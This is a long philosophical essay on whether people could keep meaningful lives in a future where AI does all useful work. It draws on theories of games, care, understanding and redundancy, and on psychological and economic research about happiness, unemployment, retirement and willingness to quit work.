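Rüther determines the scope of a loss by asking whether AI replaces a task wholly or partly, whether people keep a veto, how many people it affects, and for how long. For existing workplaces, nobody has yet supplied the premise that Scripter found missing. For contented humanity, we can stipulate that the change is complete and permanent and affects everyone. Even then, the arguments show a loss only where AI does the task or the task is no longer needed. To show that people also lose meaning when AI could do their task but doesn't, Tasioulas needs more than a feeling of pointlessness, because that feeling may be mistaken.

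The boldest claims are about how severe the loss of meaning would be, and they have the least support. Tasioulas warns of an "evaluative void", but besides achievement he names play, friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience as goods, and he does not show that AI would take these other goods away. Rüther allows that gains in health or convenience may offset some losses of meaning. Even Stevenson, whose theory implies the greatest loss, treats meaning as only one of several ways a life can be good, along with fulfillment, purpose, significance, morality and the person's welfare. He could therefore consider most lives in contented humanity nearly meaningless but still well worth living.

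## The case that meaning survives: play, love and understanding

A machine can take over diagnosis or flood defence because the people who benefit want only the result. But much of what people do matters to them partly because they do it themselves. A chess player wants to play the game, and a father who reads to his daughter wants to be the one reading to her. People who think a contented humanity could keep its meaning mostly base their case on activities like these.

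### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers try to get a ball into a hole, and they accept rules against dropping it in by hand because there would be no golf without those rules. A machine that put every ball into its hole would therefore not give them what they want from the game.

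Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply whatever anyone wants, and argued that games would be the only thing left worth doing. Two of his characters still want to work, so John Striver takes up carpentry and William Seeker takes up science. Because the machines could immediately supply the house Striver is building and the answer Seeker is looking for, Suits thinks both men are playing games. He compares Seeker to someone who does a crossword without looking up the solution. A medical researcher in contented humanity is in Seeker's position. Suits would say she is playing a demanding game, and that nobody should complain that a game is useless.

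Hurka argues in "Games and the Good" (2006) that a demanding game can be worth playing because difficulty can be valuable in itself. He compares difficulty with knowledge. It is better to know a law of physics, which explains many other facts, than to know how many grains of sand are on a beach. Similarly, a difficult achievement ties many smaller ones together. A chess player moves a pawn to free a bishop, frees the bishop to threaten a rook, and so on until checkmate. The more such steps a player has to plan and carry out, the more valuable her success is, even though the final position of the pieces has no value in itself.

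Hurka rejects Suits's view that games are the highest good. He thinks that if two activities are equally difficult, the one with a good result is better. So a surgeon who turns to chess after machines take over surgery keeps the value of doing something difficult but loses the value of healing her patients.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher considers two ways for people to live well once machines do the work. They could merge with machines and stay productive, or they could retreat into a "utopia of games". He prefers the games, mainly because merging with machines would keep people tied to employment. Chess and sport count as well as computer games, provided the stakes are trivial and the players know it. Danaher admits that such games would not restore the link between human effort and valuable results, but he thinks they would still give people room to plan, to be ingenious,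 and to practise virtues such as courage and generosity.

In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther use these conditions to argue against Danaher. He favours a hybrid theory, on which a meaningful achievement requires both effort and a valuable result. They argue that a game with trivial stakes has no such result, and that players who know this cannot rationally aim at one. They grant that courage and ingenuity contribute to people's welfare, but they treat meaning as a separate value. They imagine that Sisyphus's stone rolls back down a million times and then stays at the top. He now has an achievable goal and a formidable artificial obstacle, as in a game, but they doubt that this makes his task meaningful.

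The Sisyphus example is a weaker objection than it seems. The gods force Sisyphus to roll his stone, so his attempt is not voluntary and he is not playing a game by Suits's definition. Pushing the same stone a million times also has almost none of the complexity that Hurka values. A fairer test would be a woman who chooses chess and spends forty years getting better at it. Her chess would probably meet Wolf's standard of worth, since many people have valued the game for centuries. But Wolf also thinks that an activity's value should be in some proportion to the time a person devotes to it, which makes it harder to accept a life devoted to chess as meaningful, and harder still to accept a whole society of such lives.

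Suits was uneasy about this too. Towards the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of utopians who decide that their lives are not worth living unless they are useful. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. The people of contented humanity have evidently avoided this, but only because they can stay absorbed in a game while knowing that nothing depends on it.

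### The case against retreating to games

*All Play and No Work?* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2025) rejects the retreat that Suits and Danaher recommend. It distinguishes work that is valuable only for what it produces from work that is also valuable in itself, such as scientific and philosophical research and the creation of art. Automating the second kind is a separate threat to human well-being, and one that is harder to address. If AI can do this work more efficiently, people may have less incentive to do it, and humanity could lose many skills. The article argues that even if people carried on, the mere existence of the AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of their work. It concludes that this gives us a reason to slow the development of AI, though stronger considerations could outweigh it.

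The point about skills is a serious objection to Suits, because Seeker's game requires years of scientific training, and few people would go through that if nobody paid them or used the results. But this is a prediction, and many amateurs practise hard at sports and musical instruments with no prospect of pay.

The claim about the mere existence of AI is much bolder. Golfers lose nothing when a machine can put the ball in the hole, so the claim holds for research only if research differs from golf. It may well differ, since most researchers care about the answer, while golfers don't care about the ball once the round is over. If so, a researcher who keeps working after the AI has found the answer can't just treat her research as a game, because she would have to stop caring about the answer, which is what made her a researcher.

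In *Self‑Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) argue against holding AI back. They think that shielding people from the technology would not preserve the self-esteem and meaning they get from their occupations, and that a more drastic halt would be too great a sacrifice, given AI's expected benefits. They instead recommend a life of play, or a life of excellence in collaboration with machines. Such collaboration would do little for contented humanity, whose machines do not need human partners. Play remains available and may well protect people's self-esteem. But self-esteem is a person's opinion of herself, and being the best in the world at flip cup could give her plenty of it without making her life meaningful.

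### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom would replace useful work with more than games. In *Deep Utopia*, he takes redundancy further than Danaher does by imagining machines that could put knowledge straight into people's heads, so that studying would lose its practical point along with employment. He offers five defences against the emptiness that might follow. The last column of the table contains inferences about how the theories of meaning from earlier sections apply to each defence.

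| Defence | What people would have | Does it supply meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Minds that feel far better than ours do | No, only happiness |
| Texture of experience | Pleasure in beauty or truth, as opposed to blank bliss | Some, if appreciating good things counts |
| Activity for its own sake | Absorbing things to do, such as dancing | Yes for many subjectivists; for Wolf, only if the activity is worth loving |
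| Artificial purpose | Goals that people adopt in order to have something to strive for | Disputed |
| Social and cultural entanglement | Goals that depend on other people's wishes or on traditions, and that a machine cannot fulfil on a person's behalf | Yes, on most accounts |

The second defence works only if the experience is of something real. Nozick's experience machine could give people the thrill of understanding a theorem they did not in fact understand, and for Wolf or Metz that thrill would supply no more meaning than the first defence does.

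A real case makes a problem with the third defence easier to see. *The breaking of the world* (Strickler, 2026) quotes an online commenter who had worked for 24 years on one of the mathematical problems for which OpenAI recently published proposed proofs. He had spent thousands of hours on it and had really enjoyed them. Hearing that someone had solved it made him sad, and he compared the feeling to learning that a former girlfriend had died. The news did not change how much he had enjoyed those hours. He may be sad only because the fun is over, but it seems more likely that he also wanted to solve the problem, and that he enjoyed the work partly because he might. People probably enjoy much of what they do "for its own sake" partly because they might achieve something by it.

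Artificial purposes avoid the difficulty, because a person can choose a goal that only her own effort will achieve. If her goal is to climb a mountain on foot, a helicopter could take her to the top but could not do the climbing for her. Such a goal may give her a real reason to act, or she may only be pretending to have one.

Suppose Ines has nothing to do, so she promises to knit her sister Ruth a blanket by hand. An AI could make an identical blanket in minutes, but Ines would break her promise if she gave Ruth that one, so only Ines can do what she promised.

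If Ruth already has a cupboard full of blankets and agreed only to humour her sister, the promise still binds Ines and gives her some reason to knit. But the reason is weak, because Ines made the promise to give herself a reason to knit, and Ruth could remove it at any moment by saying "don't bother", leaving Ines with none.

Suppose instead that Ruth would treasure a blanket her sister had made. Even if Ruth released Ines from the promise, Ines would still have a good reason to knit, because Ruth would love the result and no machine could produce it. This reason is as real as any that people have today, and the promise adds little to it. Because the reason comes from Ruth's wish, it belongs to Bostrom's fifth defence, not his fourth. Artificial purposes seem to work best when they rest partly on reasons that would exist without them.

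In an awkward case in between, Ruth might want the blanket only because she thinks Ines needs a purpose, while Ines knits only because she thinks Ruth wants it. Both sisters are being kind, but if they talked honestly, neither would have a reason to continue with the blanket.

### Bostrom's own account of meaning

On Bostrom's account, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if it meets three conditions. First, it must be encompassing, able to fill or guide a large part of their life. Making a blanket might keep Ines busy for a winter, but that is not enough. Second, the person must have a strong reason to embrace the purpose. Third, that reason must come from a context outside their everyday existence.

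A religious vocation meets all three conditions if the religion is true, because a god's plan covers a whole life and does not depend on anyone's daily concerns. Fighting to abolish slavery probably met them too. Pleasure fails the last condition. Ruth's wish for a blanket seems to fail it as well, because the wish belongs to the ordinary life the sisters share.

Bostrom's account is much more demanding than Wolf's, which lets people find meaning in a garden or a cello. Many people today have no single purpose that fills their lives and comes from beyond them, so on Bostrom's account they have no such meaning to lose. Those who do have one often get it from a great cause, such as ending a disease or a war, and AI would remove most of these causes by achieving their goals. Religious believers would be in much the same position as before. A future run by AI might therefore preserve this kind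 of meaning mainly for people whose purpose is not to solve a problem that a machine could solve.

### Caring for one another

Knell and Rüther think people can find enough meaning without either a great cause or a utopia of games. They propose, in part, that people keep looking after one another. They expect automation to leave nursing, teaching, childcare and therapy largely to humans, and to create enough wealth to pay for much more of all four. Governments could then share out the work, so that everyone who wanted to could train for it and do a few hours a week for a fee. This work would be meaningful because it would make people healthier, better educated and less lonely.

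The proposal assumes, as Knell and Rüther openly state, that robots will not have consciousness or genuine empathy. Contented humanity is a harder case because AI already runs its nursing homes. A machine may also not need feelings to compete with people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy and wasn't getting the support she needed from her care providers. She found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had a better bedside manner and was better at diagnosing the problem.

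Friendship and parenthood are safer than nursing as sources of meaning because it matters who the friend or parent is. A father can have a machine teach his daughter to read, but it cannot replace him as her father. If he sends one to her school play in his place, he has still missed the play. A friend's sympathy is likewise welcome because it comes from this friend, who knows what happened last year and could have spent the evening elsewhere.

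But even if nobody else can take over a role, other people may stop wanting anyone to fill it. A daughter who confides in an AI companion still has only one father, but he has less to do as her father. Strickler fears something like this. He asks what will happen when machines provide what makes someone a good friend, and whether we will talk less to each other and more to software owned by companies. He does not want other people to stop needing him. He answers that a conversation matters because another person has chosen to be there. That is a good reason to prefer the friend, but it protects friendship only as long as people act on it, and a tired person at midnight may prefer whoever answers first.

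### What happens when relationships are all that is left

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier accepts that relationships will give people structure, identity and meaning once machines do everything else, but she fears the result. Her evidence comes from societies whose members did not seek meaning in work.

The duc de Saint-Simon lived at Versailles among the finest theatre and music in Europe, but spent most of his life disputing which families could use a heraldic emblem and who could wear a certain hat in the presence of dukes. In the 1950s, the sociologist Herbert Gans studied working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. They had warm, close friendships and saw the same relatives and childhood friends almost every evening. They were also extremely conformist, and a boy who did too well at school might face merciless bullying.

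Collier's closest parallel to contented humanity is a group of rich women in a Midwestern city whom Susan Ostrander interviewed for a 1984 study. They had every comfort, and almost none had a job. They filled their time serving on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, and most enjoyed it, but they had trouble naming anything they had accomplished. One of the most dedicated told Ostrander, with some embarrassment, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

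Collier's examples are not a fair sample of lives built on relationships, and snobbery or poverty explains much of what is wrong with those lives. She points out that the courtiers inherited centuries of feudal custom and that our society has a much saner starting point. Her examples suggest that people with no outside project may put much of their effort into defending their place in the group, but they do not show that love adds nothing to a life's meaning. The illusion of being useful satisfied the Midwestern women, so they also seem to have wanted more than one another's company.

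### Understanding for oneself

Knell and Rüther also propose that people can find meaning in science and art by understanding what others have discovered and created. They do not suggest that everyone should produce science or art, because there would be too many papers for anyone to read and too many paintings for anyone to look at. Most philosophers who write about meaning, including Wolf, have required something more active than understanding.

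Knell and Rüther give three reasons for the change. First, people already think of studying a science or reading a great novel closely as meaningful, not merely useful. Second, the emphasis on striving may be a prejudice of modern Western culture and its Protestant ethic, a prejudice that Aristotle's ideal of the contemplative life could correct. Third, understanding is never purely passive, since it can take enormous effort to follow a scientific theory or hear what is going on in a symphony.

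This kind of understanding is hard to make redundant. Even if an AI understands general relativity before I do, it can't understand it for me. It also doesn't matter whether the theory came from Einstein or a machine, unless the reader partly values contact with another human mind, as many readers of novels would say they do.

A good AI tutor could let far more people understand relativity, but it could also produce a summary whenever the argument got hard, and a student who always took the summary would know that the theory is true without seeing why. The knowledge implant from *Deep Utopia* is more troubling because it would produce real understanding. Someone who received it would have lost nothing if understanding alone is what counts. But she would have made no effort, which removes Knell and Rüther's third reason for calling understanding meaningful, and Metz would give her less credit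 than a student who had worked for it. To keep the effort, people would have to decline the implant and study the old way, which would make learning like Suits's crossword.

Knell and Rüther leave open whether understanding something gives as much meaning as creating it. They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that people with little talent for caring and little interest in science or art would have less meaningful lives than others, however happy they were. Education could reduce the difference by giving more people such interests, which is one reason Knell and Rüther want so many of the new part-time jobs to be in teaching.

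### Optimism from the AI companies

The heads of two leading AI companies give shorter versions of these answers. Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that the 2030s may not differ wildly from today in the ways that matter most, because people will still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes. His prediction is plausible, but he doesn't address whether those things would be enough for people who had nothing else to do.

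Altman now seems to doubt that this situation will arise. Tangermann (2026) reports him as saying that even AI will never lead to a shorter working week. Altman said on a podcast that people will be much busier after superintelligence than they expected, and that they will complain about it but "secretly" be happy. This forecast is about happiness, and people can be happily busy with things that nobody needs, as the ladies on the opera boards were.

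In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls the question of human purpose "a matter of attitude". He writes that people do not have to be the best in the world at something to find purpose, and that they can find it for very long periods in stories and projects they love. In his view, society only has to break the link between producing economic value and having self-worth, though he warns that it may handle this badly.

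Amodei is right that few people need to be the best. But a mediocre nurse on an understaffed ward still has patients who depend on her, so his point addresses the worry that AI will outperform people, not the worry that nobody will need them. Treating purpose as a matter of attitude also assumes something close to subjectivism. Wolf would agree that people need projects they love, but would also ask whether those projects deserve that love. Amodei himself seems to want more than the right attitude. He worries elsewhere in the essay that an AI could watch people's every move and tell them what to do, giving them a "good" life without freedom "or any pride of accomplishment". If attitude were all that mattered, people could make up for the missing pride by no longer wanting it.

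Since then, Amodei has mostly spoken about subjects other than meaning. In September he proposed that AI companies slow down their most advanced research, and *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that his reason was the risk of losing control of the technology. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could be relics of the past in less than a decade. If so, much of medicine would soon reach the third grade of redundancy, in which the need itself has gone. It would be perverse to regret that, but the people who now fight those diseases would need some other project to love.

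### Chapman: meanings fade and others grow

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), Chapman (2026) expects that what people find meaningful would change if AI could do everything better than they can, but that not much meaning would disappear and there might be far more of it. Particular meanings fade all the time, and new ones replace them. A love affair that once seemed momentous no longer does, and a public quarrel that obsessed people a few years ago is mostly forgotten.

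Chapman suggests that people worry about AI partly because they look for meaning in the wrong place. They imagine that it lies in what they may one day achieve, so they fear a world that leaves them nothing to hope for. He thinks that meaning exists only here and now, and that superintelligence can't take it away.

That would make redundancy almost harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with long projects. Kauppinen's Maria takes night classes for years, and the meaning of doing so seems to depend partly on what comes of it, as Metz says of the man who digs a ditch against a flood. Chapman can reply that each evening in the classroom had its own meaning, which is probably true, but this does not explain why it would matter so much to Maria if the university burned down before she graduated.

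Chapman also argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, because most people find it tiresome and mainly enjoy the company. This is a claim about what people find meaningful, but on Metz's or Stevenson's view, work can give a person's life meaning whether or not she feels it. A hospital cleaner, for example, may be bored all day and still keep patients from dying of infections. Wolf would say that the cleaner lacks the necessary attachment to her work, and so would lose little meaning if a robot took it over. Chapman's point is therefore strongest for people who accept Wolf's requirement that a person care about what she does.

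For people who liked the company but not the work, Chapman suggests that a greatly improved village life could keep the pleasure and drop the tedium. He expects readers to object that village life seems constricted and repetitive. Collier's account of the people of Boston's West End, whom Gans called "urban villagers", gives this objection some support. An AI could relieve their poverty, and Gans found that their habits were already loosening as their economic conditions improved. But paid work was part of that change. In America, unlike in Italy, women could work outside the home, and Collier adds that even their brothers could not ignore the labour market forever. In contented humanity, the labour market would no longer loosen people's habits in this way.

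## Whether meaning and happiness come apart in people's lives

So far the dispute has relied mostly on invented examples, such as a Sisyphus who loves his stone and a dermatologist with an app. Psychologists and economists have studied real people, including many who no longer work. They ask them how happy they are and how meaningful they find their lives, so they measure felt meaning.

That feeling can be mistaken. Kauppinen imagines a clerk who enjoys a life of filling in timesheets that others will shred unread. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* mentions the opposite case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who pioneered handwashing in maternity wards but became depressed.

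The clerk might score high on a survey and Semmelweis low, so surveys can't show that a contented person's life lacks meaning. But surveys can help show whether people would be content if nobody needed them.

### Happiness against felt meaning

In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 American adults online three times over a month. Respondents rated statements such as "In general I consider myself happy" and "In general I consider my life to be meaningful" on a scale from 1 to 7. They decided for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant.

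In two surveys, happy people mostly found their lives meaningful too. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one person in seven or eight would be happier than average but find life less meaningful than average, compared with one in four if happiness and felt meaning were unrelated.

Baumeister and colleagues then looked for things that predict one but not the other. They calculated how strongly each thing goes with happiness among people who find life equally meaningful, and how strongly it goes with felt meaning among people who are equally happy. The standard formula for the first of these is

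(a − b × c) ÷ √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

where *a* is the thing's correlation with happiness, *b* is its correlation with felt meaning, and *c* is the correlation between happiness and felt meaning. For helping people in need, *a* is 0.11 and *b* is 0.24. If *c* is 0.63, the result is about −0.05, close to the −0.06 that the researchers report. So people who help others are slightly happier than average, but no happier than other people who find life just as meaningful. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that helping makes life more meaningful and that the added meaning makes the helper happier.

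The table gives some of their adjusted results. "None" means that there was no statistically significant link.

| | Link with happiness | Link with felt meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding life easy | 0.35 | None |
| Good health | 0.31 | None |
| Being able to buy what one wants | 0.38 | None |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Time spent bored | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Helping people in need | None | 0.23 |
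| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Number of bad events in one's life | −0.38 | 0.18 |

Baumeister and colleagues use results like these to describe a happy but relatively meaningless life. Someone living this life has few worries, easily gets what she wants, takes more than she gives, and thinks little about the past or the future. This resembles the life of a contented humanity, since a rich automated economy could most readily supply ease, health and money.

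But the sketch is a composite of statistical tendencies and is easy to overinterpret. The first three rows show only that people with easy, healthy or prosperous lives find life no more meaningful than *equally happy* people do. Because they are happier than average, they probably also find their lives more meaningful than average. The study therefore gives no reason to expect that making life easier would lower felt meaning, though it gives some reason to worry about a life without demanding commitments or anyone to help.

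The method also favoured contrasts. Baumeister and colleagues searched many correlations for ones that pointed in different directions, and they left out a few that made little sense to them. They call their results tentative for this reason. Such a survey also can't show what causes what. Raising children or fighting for a cause may bring both stress and meaning, but people who go through a bad time may also look for meaning in it afterwards.

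### Kauppinen's objection

Kauppinen thinks that studies like this one separate felt meaning only from a narrow notion of happiness. He takes happiness to be a person's whole emotional condition, including her moods, emotions and pleasures. Each counts according to how much it shapes what she notices, wants and thinks about, so a settled confidence that her life is going somewhere counts far more than the pleasure of an ice cream.

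He analyses felt meaning as pride in what one has done, fulfillment in what one is doing, and confident hope about what comes next. These are positive emotions that shape a person's whole outlook, so on his account they are part of happiness, and comparing felt meaning with happiness means comparing a part with the whole.

Kauppinen explains the difference the survey found by arguing that Americans who can define happiness as they like will think of "smiley-face feelings", the stereotype in their culture. He points out that people's answers about happiness correlated most closely with how often they felt good. He is also suspicious of the answers about meaning. People who said that watching television or emailing reflected who they were tended to call their lives more meaningful, but he doubts that they saw these activities as giving their lives a point.

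The objection is partly about how to use the word "happiness". Someone who uses it to mean only feeling good, or being satisfied with one's life, can accept everything Kauppinen says about pride and hope and still find that these vary somewhat independently of cheerfulness. But the objection also affects how we should imagine a contented humanity. If Kauppinen is right, being cheerful and well entertained would not make people fully happy. They would also have to feel proud of what they had done and hopeful about what they were going to do, even though nobody needed them to do any of it.

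They might well feel this way even if their pride and hope were not fitting, but Kauppinen holds that a life actually has meaning only if those feelings are fitting. A contented humanity could therefore have all the felt meaning that happiness requires and still be in the same position as the clerk with the timesheets.

### Satisfied people and satisfied countries

A larger body of research on individuals has found much the same. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven, 2023) collected 171 findings from 75 studies of groups as different as Polish cancer patients and fifteen-year-olds in dozens of countries. People who saw more meaning in their lives were generally much more satisfied with them. How much people searched for meaning had little relation to how satisfied they were.

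Some of this correlation comes from how the questionnaires are worded. One widely used test of purpose asks people whether their lives are empty and full of despair or running over with exciting things. A happy person will score well on that item whether or not she has a purpose. Psychologists also have reason to think that a good mood itself makes people more inclined to find life meaningful. If so, most people in a contented world would probably say in surveys that their lives were meaningful, partly because they were content.

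The relationship is reversed among countries, where higher average satisfaction tends to go with fewer people saying that their lives have an important purpose or meaning. This is the best evidence that whole populations can be satisfied while feeling relatively little meaning, and it is closer to the case of a contented humanity in a future run by AI than any comparison between individuals. It is still weak evidence about such a future, because satisfied countries differ from dissatisfied ones in wealth, religion, family size and much else, and any of these could explain the pattern.

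Sameer and colleagues conclude that people have no innate need for meaning, although a sense of meaning can make them more satisfied in other ways. If they are right, people could adapt to a life with less meaning. Wolf could accept this, because she does not say that people without meaning must feel its absence.

### How people judge other people's lives

Psychologists have also tested whether people use the word "meaningful" as Wolf's theory predicts. They describe an invented person to participants, varying how fulfilled the person feels and how much good the person does, and then ask how meaningful the person's life is.

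In six experiments with 2,539 participants, people rated a life as more meaningful when the person living it felt interested and fulfilled, even if the fulfillment came from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. They also gave higher ratings to lives that had better effects on others, and each factor made a difference on its own. But fulfillment did not make up for spending a life doing something morally bad. In a separate set of experiments, participants saw more meaning in the lives of people who were competent and successful and who pursued valuable goals.

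The ratings therefore fit Wolf's conditions of attraction and worth, but not her claim about how they combine. Wolf thinks fulfillment without worth gives a life no meaning, as with the man who copies out *War and Peace*. Most participants seem to think that more of either attraction or worth adds some meaning, even when the other is missing. This is awkward for Wolf because she starts from what most people believe. She could reply that participants who say the copyist's life has some meaning may be describing how it must seem to him.

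By the participants' standards, someone who happily works on a medical problem that an AI has already solved would have a fairly meaningful life, though a less meaningful one than if her work cured people. These experiments show how people apply the concept of a meaningful life, and most people have had little reason to apply it to a world in which nobody's work is needed.

### Life after paid work

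The nearest evidence we have for a future run by AI comes from people who have stopped working. In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, recounts that the villagers borrowed fewer library books and stopped attending cultural events, although they had more time for both. The men without work also walked more slowly in the street.

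The villagers were also poor, and poverty could explain much of their apathy. Later researchers have tried to separate the effects of poverty from those of not working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews their findings, along with research on retired people, lottery winners and others who do not work or do not need to. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, and they chose the studies by their own judgment rather than by a fixed protocol.

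Some of the best evidence on unemployment comes from factory closures. When a plant shuts, everyone loses their job, so researchers can largely rule out that unhappy people were more likely to be dismissed. Closures and other job losses harm people's mental health and lower their life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs in a closure were 79% more likely to die that year, and their risk was still 11% higher twenty years later.

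Yet some researchers have found that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day as people with jobs. Being unemployed is unpleasant, but so is a lot of work, and unemployed people spend more of the day on leisure. The two things we have been calling happiness therefore differ here, since people without work may feel as good as before but be much less satisfied with their lives.

In large American surveys, more than 90% of retired people say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people as they retired found that well-being hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and rose steadily for 5%. It found no group whose well-being fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

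Chan and colleagues report that retirement is associated with a small fall in eudaimonic well-being, which includes purpose and personal growth. This is probably the clearest case of happiness and felt meaning diverging in the way that contented humanity requires, since most people stay satisfied while their sense of purpose drops a little. But when people retire from poorly paid or physically demanding jobs, their sense of purpose often rises, perhaps because they have more time for their grandchildren.

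Choice explains much of the difference between retirement and unemployment. Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they were forced out, for instance by illness or redundancy, and they fare more like the unemployed. Similarly, in one study, stay-at-home mothers who wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including mothers who worked only because they needed the money.

Volunteering also helps. Among older adults, as little as an hour a week is associated with greater life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose, and more than two hours adds little. Chan and colleagues infer that people may need far less than a full-time job to get these benefits. This is encouraging for a future with only a little useful work to go round, but less so for contented humanity, because volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. They may find it hard to feel appreciated if, for example,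 the food bank where they volunteer would run better without them.

### Would people give up their jobs?

A future without work might also come about because people wanted it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what they valued in their jobs. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers into four groups according to what they rated as most important:

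- 33% valued the work for its own sake.
- 26% valued the pay and benefits.
- 23% valued the company of other people.
- 17% valued the status.

One-third may be an overestimate of the share who value work for its own sake. About 2,000 of these workers gave two or three things the same highest rating. Jacobs broke such ties in favour of whichever thing fewer people in the whole workforce rated highest. Someone who gave the maximum score to both purpose and pay therefore counts as valuing the work for its own sake. Jacobs reports that his findings are consistent when he does not break ties.

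Jacobs counts a job as valuable for its own sake if it gives the worker a sense of purpose, lets her learn new skills, or contributes to society. Being replaced by AI threatens some of these more than others. If an AI did a doctor's work, she would no longer help her patients, but she could keep learning medicine for as long as she liked.

Jacobs then asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority would leave for 80% and about 75% would leave for their full salary, but 20% would refuse even 120%. The figure for India, 29%, is much higher than in the other three countries, but the Indian sample has a disproportionate share of educated city-dwellers.

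In Jacobs's model, the income that would just persuade someone to leave is

required income = salary + (value of work beyond pay − value of life outside work) ÷ value of money

where the value of work and of life outside it includes purpose, company and status. Someone who gets far more of these at work than she would elsewhere will demand more than her salary. Someone who will leave for 80% of it must expect life outside work to be better in these respects, or must dislike the job for some other reason. Most workers are in this second position. Even among those who value their work for its own sake, only 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who work mainly for the money.

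Lottery winners seem to contradict this. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, even though the average prize in one American study was worth $7.2 million. But lottery winners can keep both the prize and their salary, whereas Jacobs's workers would have had to quit to get the income. Many winners also used their money to cut their hours or take unpaid leave. In addition, the winners were describing what they did, while Jacobs's workers were guessing what they would do.

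Neither result shows that people would be happy to be useless. When Jacobs asked how people would spend their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 57% of those who valued work for its own sake chose volunteering or caring for others. Among those who valued status, 55% would look for another job or start a business. Only those who worked for the money mostly wanted leisure (79%). Many workers, then, would be glad to leave their present jobs but expect to find something else to do that somebody needs, and there would be much less of that in contented humanity.

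### When nobody else is working either

All of these people live in societies where most adults work, which may make life without a job harder. German researchers followed unemployed people who reached retirement age. Their incomes and daily routines barely changed, but they became significantly more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people without jobs passed the early retirement age. Much of their distress seems to have come from the shame of not working when others thought they should.

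Unemployment also does less psychological harm to people whose partners are out of work too, or who have many unemployed neighbours. This suggests that the harm would shrink further if nobody had a job. Susskind doubts that today's findings about work and meaning would hold in a world where most adults did not work. He notes that Plato and Aristotle thought manual work unfit for a citizen, so today's respect for work is not a permanent feature of human life.

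Citizens of the Gulf states have come somewhat closer to a life without economic pressure. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, in secure, well-paid jobs with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector employees, and many young people in the Gulf preferred to wait unemployed for a public job. Good pay may explain most of this, but these workers do not seem to need a heavy workload to be satisfied. They also had the status of a job, whether or not the state needed everyone it hired.

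So a contented humanity is psychologically plausible, especially if people come to it gradually and by choice, keep their friends, and have something to do. A sudden loss of jobs that left half the population working would be much more likely to produce another Marienthal.

It is harder to predict how people would feel if nobody had ever needed them. Today's retired people can look back on a career or on children they brought up, and other people think they have earned their rest. If felt meaning includes pride in what one has done, as Kauppinen thinks, their past may contribute more to it than the surveys show. People born into contented humanity would have no such past, though they would also have no lost career to miss.

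## Whether an activity loses meaning because a machine can do it better

A retired doctor can look back on work that her patients needed. Suppose she learns that, during her last ten years on the ward, a machine in the next room could have treated them better. Whether this should change what she thinks of those years depends partly on whether we count the results of her work or how those results compare with what would have happened without her.

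### Contribution and difference

A doctor treats 100 patients who have a dangerous infection, and cures 95 of them. An AI is standing by. If she had stayed at home, it would have treated the same patients and cured 99. Her *contribution* is what she brought about, which is 95 cures. Her *difference* is her result minus the result there would have been without her:

difference = 95 − 99 = −4

A doctor has cured many people, but four more of her patients have died than if she had stayed home and let a machine treat them. If she insists on treating patients again tomorrow so that she can be useful, others will be harmed.

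The difference she makes depends on what would have happened without her, not on what a machine can do. If her hospital can't afford the AI and her patients would have died without treatment, that difference is 95 however good the AI is.

Even before AI, a worker could make little difference to the people she served. When a hospital hires one doctor over an equally good applicant, her patients would have done just as well with him. But he then works somewhere else, perhaps in a town that had no doctor, so the world still gains a working doctor when she takes the job. AI is different because a company can run as many copies as it has computers for. A doctor who does work that an AI would have done doesn't free the AI to help patients elsewhere, since it could have helped them anyway.

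### Smuts on backup causes

Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, argues that a life is meaningful to the extent that it causes good. The person need not intend the good or know about it, and it doesn't matter whether the same good would have come about without her. He accepts, and Wolf denies, that Sisyphus's life would have some meaning if his stone happened to scare vultures away from a village.

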